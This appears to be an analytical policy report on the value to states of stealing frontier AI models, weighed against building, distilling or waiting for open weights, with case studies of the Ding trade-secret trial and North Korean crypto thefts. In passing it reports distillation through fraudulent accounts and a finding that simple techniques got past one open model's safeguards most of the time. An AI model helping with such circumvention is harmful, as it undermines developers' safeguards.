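Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

To check how unusual this was, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model turns a flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was already about three months ahead of the same trend, so Mythos Preview's lead over it was closer to four months. The lead would have been longer for a state if OpenAI blocked its requests to use GPT-5.5 for hacking.

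The evidence that models help find new flaws is weaker. Twenty-one organisations, many of them large technology companies, reported 262 per cent more serious flaws in May than the 2025 average, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million in free use. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, found one minor flaw and four false alarms in Mythos Preview's results.

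A thief would therefore have gained mainly from quicker and more reliable attacks on known flaws. Quinn, a technology journalist, reported that AISI couldn't tell from its tests whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. The selected organisations' repairs also left fewer flaws for a thief to use. But a state could use a stolen hacking model to break into AI companies, which would make the next theft cheaper and more likely to succeed.

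### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence on how much AI speeds up research at a leading developer. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

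*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes it about two-thirds faster. That is close to the most a thief could expect from the model alone, and the thief would get all of it only if it had a comparable research programme and no useful coding agents of its own. METR's figures don't show how much a developer with a fraction of Anthropic's chips would benefit.

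Faster progress can also shorten the time a stolen model stays ahead. Suppose the model is ahead of the thief's best alternative by six months of progress at the old pace. If the alternative's developers speed up by a factor of 1.4, they will catch up in a little over four months. If they double their pace, they will catch up in three.

Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better successors with little human help. If that happened, a lead of a few months might matter far more than it does now, and a model stolen just beforehand could be worth much more than any released one. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is consistent with Mowshowitz's view, but a lack of visible obstacles over the next year is weak evidence about when AI might do research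 without people.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks rivals could learn a lot from its internal data, though that is a reason to steal research secrets as well as weights.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that tests of unreleased models had led each of them, independently, to weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The two companies saw no immediate danger to the public. They withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models.

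The encryption flaws that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found are the clearest sign so far that an unreleased model can produce knowledge an intelligence service would badly want. But Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have named the affected standards, or explained whether the weaknesses break them or only undermine some of the mathematics. Official descriptions differ in tone. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes the US National Security Agency (NSA) calling the discoveries "a significant threat", while three agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

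A state that stole one of the models might not be able to repeat the work. The companies haven't disclosed how much compute it took or how much their researchers contributed. If the discovery needed thousands of running copies and a team of expert cryptographers, a small state would struggle to reproduce it. It might do better to steal the findings, which could be short enough for one employee to smuggle out. A state with strong models of its own might not need to steal the model or the findings, since two companies have already made such discoveries independently.

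The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards would hinder a paying customer much more than someone who stole the weights.

A cryptographic break could also stay valuable after other models had caught up. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to newer standards, which don't share the weaknesses, in the first half of 2027. Once everyone has moved, new messages will be safe from these weaknesses, but messages that someone has already intercepted won't be. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), the NSA has revealed that American adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If the weaknesses allow them to read it, a state with a large archive could benefit from a few months' use of a stolen model for as long as the old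 secrets matter.

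## Theft compared with building, imitating or waiting

A state that wants a frontier model can build one, train its own model on the outputs of a rival's, wait for a developer to release one for free, or steal one. The state gains from theft only as far as it beats the best of the other three options. That depends on how much each option costs, how long it takes and how good the resulting model is.

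### What it costs to build a model

Most published figures for the cost of a model, such as the reported $78 million for GPT-4, cover only the final training run. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo cites nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra and says a thief would probably save a lot more, because such figures leave out talent and infrastructure. Both models date from 2023, and training has become far more expensive since.

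The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave a much lower figure, $5.6 million, for its V3 model. In its technical report, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour and left out the cost of all earlier research and experiments.

A full account of the cost would include those experiments, failed training runs, data collection and cleaning, post-training and salaries. Developers rarely publish these costs for a single model. There may not be one right way to calculate them, since a successful experiment can improve every later model.

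Contracts for computing power give a rough idea of what it now costs to develop a major new model. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for the use of more than 220,000 chips. Only part of that $15 billion a year pays for development, because the same chips can also serve customers. If half the capacity went to research and training, and a new model took eight months, the contract would add $5 billion to the model's cost. Both assumptions are guesses, and the result leaves out staff, data and Anthropic's other data centres. Still, a full cost in the billions seems much more likely than one in the hundreds of millions.

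A company can spread that cost over its customers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier. A government that built a model only for its own ministries would have to pay the whole cost.

A state that builds its own model could save money by trying to match an older one. Ord estimates that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model falls about fourfold a year, or by half every six months. If the same rate applied to newer models, a training run that cost the leader $1 billion would cost a follower $500 million six months later and $250 million after a year. The follower would still need the chips and a capable team, but it would gain more of the expertise needed to build the next model than it would by any other route.

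### How far behind the free models are

A state that waits can get comparable open weights for free, but later. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Both are much shorter than the lag of about a year that Bengio and colleagues reproduced from 2025 data.

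The lag between open and closed models varies widely around its average. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it from the first day a closed model on public sale matched an open model's score to the day the open model's weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November 2026, equalled Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3 was already 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. If nobody published a better open model in the meantime, the lag had reached 195 days by the time Kimi K3.1 Pro cut it to 64.

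By Raschka's dates, someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its first day of sale would have led the free alternatives for 64 days, at least on this index, and someone who stole Fable 5 on its release in June would have led for at most 148. Earlier access would have lengthened either lead, and Raschka notes that the developers may have had private models with the same scores well before release.

Other estimates of the lag are longer, and the choice of tests seems to explain much of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not, and the benchmark's questions can end up in the training data. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 on nine benchmarks, including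 two the developers couldn't have seen, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

Open models also lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. An intelligence service that stole a closed model for hacking would therefore gain a longer lead than the four-month average.

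At the other extreme, some analysts think China has caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the model disproved the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3*, putting the model at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. He thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practice.

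Mowshowitz's estimate seems closer to what a state would experience, because a state would want a model for much more than front-end coding. A state that stole a newly released model might gain a lead of about six months in demanding work and two months in routine work. Mowshowitz also points out that the months are "denser now". If AI improves faster, a lead of the same length represents a larger difference in ability.

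A state may also be unwilling to use some free models. The best American open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, which matched the level Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. A government that refused to run a Chinese model would therefore be almost six months behind instead of three.

A state also cannot be sure that companies will keep publishing good models. Mozilla reports that American policymakers considered a ban during the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A state can keep and retrain a model it has already downloaded even if companies stop publishing, but it depends on others for the next one.

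### Imitating a rival's model

An imitator can get some of a rival's abilities sooner through distillation. It writes many questions, sends them to the rival's model, and discards answers that look wrong. It then trains its own model, usually called the student, to make the remaining answers more probable. If the rival's model writes out its reasoning, the student can learn from that too. In another version, the student answers the questions and the rival's model grades its answers. According to Just Security, DeepSeek used Claude in this way.

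Collecting a model's answers costs little. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total of 32 billion tokens would have cost $320,000 at $10 per million, or $1.6 million at five times that price. Fake accounts and intermediaries would add to the bill, but it would still be tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model.

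The imitator also has larger expenses. It needs a student model that is already good enough to learn from the answers, chips to train it and engineers who can tell useful answers from useless ones. A state without a developer of its own could avoid pre-training by starting from an open-weight model, but it would still need the chips and engineers.

Distillation is also limited to what the rival's customers can see. The imitator can't start until the model is on sale, and it learns little about subjects on which the model refuses to answer. It usually gets only the model's output text, whereas someone with the weights can see the probability of every possible next word, which is much more informative for training. A thief could therefore distill the model more effectively than any paying customer could, perhaps into a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

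### The American advisory and its dates

The accusations had been building for months by September 2026. According to Just Security, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic had reported. One network of intermediaries ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic closed accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in a memo that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

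On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a much more detailed accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Some requests went through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide customers' locations. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions that their companies had bought in bulk.

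The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, not a supplement to it. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence, because the amount of data a company collects doesn't show how much the data improved its models. For the same reason, the number of stolen documents was a poor measure of East Germany's gains.

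They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of the distilled data. If "true cost" means the price of the answers, the omission hardly matters, since a few billion tokens would cost well under $1 million at ordinary rates. If it means what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself, the omission could be large. A more obvious reason to distrust the figure is that it also excludes the cost of research and experiments.

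Some of the agencies' dates conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, dates the release of V3 to December 2024 and that of R1 to January 2025. Most of the twelve came out later. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, and Contrary Research dates the Claude 4 family to May. GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, both after the period the agencies give. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" were available before R1.

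The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek released updates of both models during 2025. This would explain why Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 are on the list, but Sonnet 4.5 couldn't have contributed anything by mid-2025. Most of the models listed can't explain the success of the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, though the mistake doesn't rule out distillation by DeepSeek.

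China rejected the entire US advisory on distillation. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that Mao didn't address any of the claims about individual companies, and that none of the companies was publicly known to have rebutted them. The companies' silence isn't an admission, particularly since they might face sanctions, but the six could easily have pointed out any errors in the dates.

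### How much distillation explains

The companies kept replacing thousands of banned accounts, which suggests that the answers were useful to them. Mahmood went further, testifying to the House committee on China that distillation lets Chinese companies make near-frontier models "without costly innovation".

Kimi K3's strengths and weaknesses fit this explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz thinks the model is "somewhat distilled" and finds its post-training closer to the frontier than its pre-training. Distillation should produce that pattern, because a rival's answers are most useful in the later stage. The model was also much weaker at hacking than it was overall. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly below the latest frontier models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models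 by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. American developers block many questions about hacking, so an imitator might have few good answers to copy.

But distilled data can only be a small part of what these models learn from. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the 32 billion tokens calculated above for three companies together would be about 0.2 per cent of that. A small amount of data can make a large difference in post-training, but the student model must first acquire most of its knowledge elsewhere.

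The timing also limits what Moonshot could have gained from Claude Fable 5. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable 5 went on sale in early June, a little over five weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers to refine a model that it had almost finished, but could hardly have collected the answers and then pre-trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in that time. The agencies also list older models among Moonshot's sources, and data from those could have contributed more.

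Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that Chinese developers can do without direct imitation, at least in some areas. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks on software by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview had done about five months earlier. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so Z.AI could not simply have bought millions of its answers. However, the agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, which was also good at hacking, so imitation may still have helped.

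Chips are another explanation for the Chinese companies' ability. Just Security cites an American official who said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and it acknowledges that outsiders can't easily measure how much any distillation campaign improved a model. On this evidence, distillation probably saved the companies some months and a good deal of post-training work. It is much less likely to explain most of their ability, because a company has to be able to train a strong model before distillation can improve it.

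A successful crackdown on distillation would only partly show how much Chinese developers gain from it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that restrictions on both chips and distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell which restriction caused it.

A crackdown on distillation would also make stealing the weights more attractive by making imitation harder. American companies could close accounts or, as the agencies recommend, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected imitators. A developer that restricts distillation may need to protect its weights better at the same time, but the risk of theft is no reason to permit distillation.

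### The four routes side by side

All four routes require chips to run the finished model.

| Route | Main cost | Delay | Quality | What the state can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Probably billions of dollars at the frontier, less for a follower | Months for an established developer, years for a newcomer | Up to the frontier, if it has the chips and skills | Build the next model itself |
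| Distil | Little for the answers; a capable student model, chips and engineers | Weeks or months after the rival's release | Good on the copied tasks, often weaker on others | Improve its own models, but wait for the rival's next release to copy more |
| Wait | Nothing for the weights | Roughly 2 to 10 months | Below the frontier, but the same as everyone else's copy | Retrain the model, and wait for the next one |
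| Steal | The operation and any punishment | Little, if the theft succeeds | The same as the original, without the developer's tools | Retrain the model, but steal again to stay level |

States can combine these routes. The Chinese companies build most of each model themselves, use distillation to improve it and often publish the weights, so other governments can benefit by waiting for them.

For a state with strong AI developers, the best alternative to theft is usually to build its own models, with some distillation from others. That alternative gets worse if the state lets theft displace its own research, as East Germany did. For a state without developers, the best alternative is normally to download a model or buy access to one. This leaves it worse off than a state that can build, so it has more to gain from a successful theft, but it also has fewer people who could make the stolen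 model work.

### How quickly a stolen model loses its advantage

A stolen model keeps working, but the thief gains less from it as the alternatives improve. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks. A thief who steals only one model falls behind for the same reason.

Nevo accepts that this matters if the concern is which country has the best models for economic growth, though he thinks a theft might still give a state "years of advantage". The measured lags don't support an advantage that long for a model already on sale. By Raschka's figures, even the best open model of July 2024 was only 71 days behind when it came out.

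He is more worried about misuse. He argues that a model that can help someone do something terrible doesn't become safer when its developer releases a better one a few months later. That is true, but a theft makes less difference when an equally capable model is free. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Once anyone could download such a model, a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would have added much less to the danger, because other attackers would have had similar abilities without stealing anything.

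Nevo's argument is therefore strongest for harm that a thief could do before free models catch up. In the five months before GLM-5.3, the organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A thief with a copy could have exploited some of those flaws before anyone repaired them, and the damage would have remained after a free model arrived. The argument also holds for any dangerous ability that publishers manage to leave out of open models, because a thief might then keep a lead for years.

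### A hypothetical estimate of the gain

A simple formula for the gain from a successful theft also has to allow for limited compute:

gain = monthly worth of the capability gap × share usable with available compute × months of lead left

The monthly value of the gap is how much more the state would gain each month from the stolen model than from its best alternative, if the state had as many chips as it could use.

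Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is worth $1 billion a month, the state has enough compute to get a fifth of that, and free models will catch up in six months. The state then gains $1 billion × 0.2 × 6, or $1.2 billion. A two-month lead would be worth $400 million, and a twelve-month lead $2.4 billion. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by the end of July, or about $5.4 billion a month. That covers all its models, and many customers could have managed with a free one, so $1 billion a month for the gap alone is a generous assumption.

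The formula assumes, probably not quite correctly, that the thief can use the model at once and that the gap stays the same size until it closes. If engineers need two months to get the model running well, the lead shrinks by two months. The size of the gap probably also depends on the lead, because a model twelve months ahead should be much better than one two months ahead. If the gap's initial worth is proportional to the lead, and the alternatives close it steadily, the gain is proportional to the square of the lead. The table applies these changes separately to the same hypothetical state, and keeps the initial gap at $1 billion a month for a six-month lead.

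| Lead at the time of theft | Simple formula | Two months to get it running | Gap grows with the lead and closes steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $400 million | Nothing | About $67 million |
| 6 months | $1.2 billion | $800 million | $600 million |
| 12 months | $2.4 billion | $2 billion | $2.4 billion |

The largest figure in the last column is 36 times the smallest, compared with 6 times for the simple formula. Any estimate of the gain therefore depends heavily on whether open models are two or ten months behind, which is disputed. A crackdown on distillation might also increase the gain from theft. If a thief's best alternative went from four months behind to nine, as in Ahmed's warning, the simple formula would give $1.8 billion instead of $800 million.

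Adding the cost of developing the model, on the grounds that the thief has saved that too, usually counts part of the gain twice. Suppose that, compared with using a free model, the stolen model would be worth $1.2 billion to the state in the first six months and another $1 billion over the rest of its useful life. The state could instead build an equal model for $800 million, which would be ready after six months and would then bring in the same $1 billion. Building, its best alternative, would leave it $200 million better off than waiting. Theft is worth $2.2 billion, so the gain over building is $2 billion, which already includes the $800 million saved on development.

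Adding the saved $800 million to the full $2.2 billion would give $3 billion, which overstates the gain by $1 billion, the value of the work that the state's own model would have done anyway from the seventh month. If the state cancels its project, it can count the $800 million, but only the first six months of use, which are worth $1.2 billion. The total is again $2 billion.

If building an equal model cost $3 billion, the state would have used a free model instead, and the gain from theft would be the full $2.2 billion.

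## Research secrets, source code and cryptocurrency

A state that steals a model has to steal another once free models catch up. A state with its own laboratories might gain more by stealing the developer's methods, which it can use in every model it trains afterwards. A state with no laboratories and few chips might gain more by stealing money.

### Methods or a finished model

The developer of a frontier model must decide, among other things, which data to use, how to arrange the layers and how to reward good answers. It settles most of these questions by experiment. Failed experiments are worth knowing about too, because a laboratory that learns an idea doesn't work can use its chips for something else.

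How much a secret is worth depends on how much training the thief does. If a method reaches the same result with less compute, then roughly

value of the secret = yearly spending on training × share saved × years until the method is common knowledge

Two hypothetical states steal a method that saves a fifth of the compute and stays secret for 18 months. The first spends $2 billion a year on training and experiments, so it saves $600 million. The second spends $20 million a year on retraining open-weight models, so it saves $6 million.

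If both states steal the weights of a new model worth $50 million a month more to them than their best alternative, the state with laboratories gains $100 million, because its own developers catch up in two months. The state without laboratories gains $300 million, because it would otherwise have to wait six months for an equally good open-weight model. The first state is therefore better off stealing research secrets, and the second is better off stealing weights.

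A shortage of chips makes research secrets even more valuable. If a stolen secret cuts the compute a laboratory needs for each result by a fifth, the laboratory can do as much as it could with 25 per cent more chips (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Chinese developers can't easily buy that many more chips, whatever they are willing to pay.

The formula overstates the value of secrets in some ways. It assumes that the thief can use the method at once, but East German industries gained much more from stolen information when they were already close to West German ones. A state can also often get a method legally, by hiring someone who knows it or waiting for a published paper, and in those cases theft only brings the benefit sooner. No one knows how long a typical secret lasts.

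The formula also leaves out results that are useful without any further training, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding.

### How much the weights reveal

Banerjee thinks a model's weights reveal little about how the developer made them beyond the architecture, so a thief who stole the weights would get the model but few of the methods. The estate agent's formula for house prices shows why. A thief couldn't learn from the values of *a* and *b* which sales the agent used, or that the agent tried including the size of the garden and then dropped it. A frontier model's weights are likewise the result of training, and contain no record of the steps that produced them or of the experiments that failed.

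The Chinese companies that publish their weights presumably agree, since otherwise they would be giving their methods away. But some also publish technical reports about those methods, so they may worry less about secrecy than OpenAI or Anthropic do.

One objection is that the architecture is itself a research result. A thief would learn the size and layer arrangement of a leading closed model, which its developer may have settled on only after many expensive experiments. A thief can also distill the model to transfer much of what post-training achieved, though this doesn't reveal the developer's methods.

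A more serious objection is that the thief may not need the methods. A state can improve a stolen model by training it further on its own data, without knowing how the developer produced it. The state has to start from scratch only when it wants a larger model or a new architecture. Banerjee's claim about the methods seems right, but it hardly matters to a state that would be content to retrain one stolen model for a year or two.

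### Source code and training data

A developer's training code contains many of its research secrets in a form that a computer can run, including choices that nobody documented. A thief who already had the weights would save a good deal of engineering by also taking the code that serves the model to customers. Source code is also small. Ten million lines of 40 characters each take up 400 megabytes, one five-thousandth of a 2-terabyte model, so a limit on large transfers protects code much less than it protects weights. The main drawback is that engineers write such code for their own company's chips and internal systems, so a laboratory with different hardware would have to rewrite much of it.

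Training data vary more in value. The 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V3 would take up roughly 60 terabytes at four bytes each, about 30 times as much as a 2-terabyte model. Much pre-training text comes from the public internet, where a state could collect it without stealing anything. The examples that experts write for post-training cost far more per page, but a million of them, at 2,000 tokens each, would take up only about 8 gigabytes. A rival laboratory could use them almost immediately because they don't depend on any particular chip or program.

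A state can get stolen secrets through private brokers instead of its own spies. In February 2026 the US State Department sanctioned a Russian, Sergey Zelenyuk, and his company, which trades as Operation Zero. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes them as brokers of secrets stolen from an American company. The sanctions were the first action under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which came into force in January 2023.

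### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer files

The fullest public account of a theft of AI secrets comes from a criminal trial in San Francisco. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded confidential documents to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Some of the documents described Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and its systems built from graphics processors. Others covered the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, and a network card that moves data between them. None of the reports mentions model weights.

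Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, while the Department of Justice refers to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. The lower page count probably covers only the material that prosecutors relied on. At the trial they concentrated on 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

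While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, saying that he planned to help China match the rest of the world in computing power.

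On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence and let the theft counts stand. The evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September and October 2023, but he had finished uploading the files by April of that year. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

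On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

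On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities under the law used in the Operation Zero case: Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three partnerships linked to MiraclePlus. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the sanctions bar Americans from investing in these entities or buying significant amounts of their debt, but don't freeze the entities' assets.

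Nobody has shown publicly that the files benefited anyone. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. At sentencing the defence argued that Google had suffered no actual loss. It also cited the judge's finding that Ding never built a product from the documents and seemed unable to get his start-up going, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

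The prosecution had told the jury that the documents would let someone "skip huge parts of the design process" of a supercomputer that Google had taken more than ten years to build. Both sides could be right, because the prosecution was describing what a capable team could do with the files and the defence was describing what Ding did with them. An established chip company might have saved years, though it would still have needed a factory able to make the chips. The case is therefore a good example of a successful theft that brought the thief almost nothing, but it is a poor guide to what an intelligence service working with such a company could gain.

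The defence also argued that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents, so Google hadn't treated them as secrets. This wide access also illustrates why research secrets are harder to protect than weights, since engineers need to read a design to use it.

### North Korea's thefts

The gain from stolen cryptocurrency is much easier to measure. A blockchain, the shared ledger that records who owns which coins, is usually public, so anyone can see how much left a victim's account and look up its market price. Working out who took it is harder. The analysis firm Elliptic combines evidence from the ledgers with laundering patterns and intelligence sources, but says that attribution to North Korea "is not an exact science" (SecurityWeek, 2025).

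On about 21 February 2025, hackers stole roughly $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking campaign it calls TraderTraitor. By then the hackers had converted some of the stolen funds into bitcoin and other currencies and spread them over thousands of addresses. According to Gerut (2026), the hackers got in through the laptop of a software developer at another company, whose platform Bybit relied on.

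The Bybit theft accounted for most of what North Korea stole that year. Garcia (2025) reports in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* that Chainalysis, another analysis firm, put North Korea's 2025 total at about $2 billion, or 59 per cent of the more than $3.4 billion stolen worldwide. TRM Labs, a competitor, counted only $2.7 billion worldwide but also thought that more than half had gone to North Korea, according to Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft*.

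North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts looked smaller for most of 2026. TRM Labs counted $643 million in the first six months, two-thirds of the world total, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Then on 29 October hackers emptied wallets at Binance, the world's largest exchange. Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026) gives TRM's estimate that $6.36 billion was stolen across ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes. TRM and Chainalysis attribute the theft to TraderTraitor.

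TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* now puts the country's 2026 thefts at $7.4 billion, more than half of its total since 2017. One theft accounts for about 86 per cent of the 2026 figure, so annual totals depend more on whether a very large theft succeeded than on how active the hackers were.

Chainalysis calculates that North Korea's share of all reported losses rose from 15 per cent in 2021 to nearly 89 per cent in 2026, up to 29 October. *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 品傳媒, notes that the coverage doesn't explain whether this includes the coins Binance lost that day. It probably does, since Chainalysis attributes $13.24 billion to North Korea since 2021, more than twice what TRM counts since 2017 without Binance.

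### How much survives laundering

North Korea can't spend most of the cryptocurrency it steals until someone exchanges it for ordinary money. Exchanges refuse coins they recognise as stolen, and the companies that issue stablecoins (tokens meant to stay worth one dollar) can freeze them wherever they are held. After the Binance theft, the first freezes came within an hour. Chainalysis reported soon afterwards that about $2.8 billion of the $6.4 billion had been frozen.

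That leaves at most $3.6 billion before middlemen take their share. TRM found that North Korea increasingly leaves the final exchange to a network of Chinese underground brokers, whose fees aren't public. North Korea would keep $2.4 billion if fees, falling prices and later freezes took a third of the remainder, or $1.2 billion if they took two-thirds. Either amount would be large for such a poor country. A United Nations panel of experts once estimated that stolen cryptocurrency supplied half of North Korea's foreign currency, according to 이 (2026), in *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정*.

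The freezing also shows that a headline figure isn't what the thief gains, even for an asset with a market price. If the frozen coins go back to Binance, its loss is $3.6 billion and North Korea can't gain more than that, so the two figures are at least related. With trade secrets, Kao and Tadepalli found that a victim can lose a great deal while the thief gains little.

### Coins, secrets and weights

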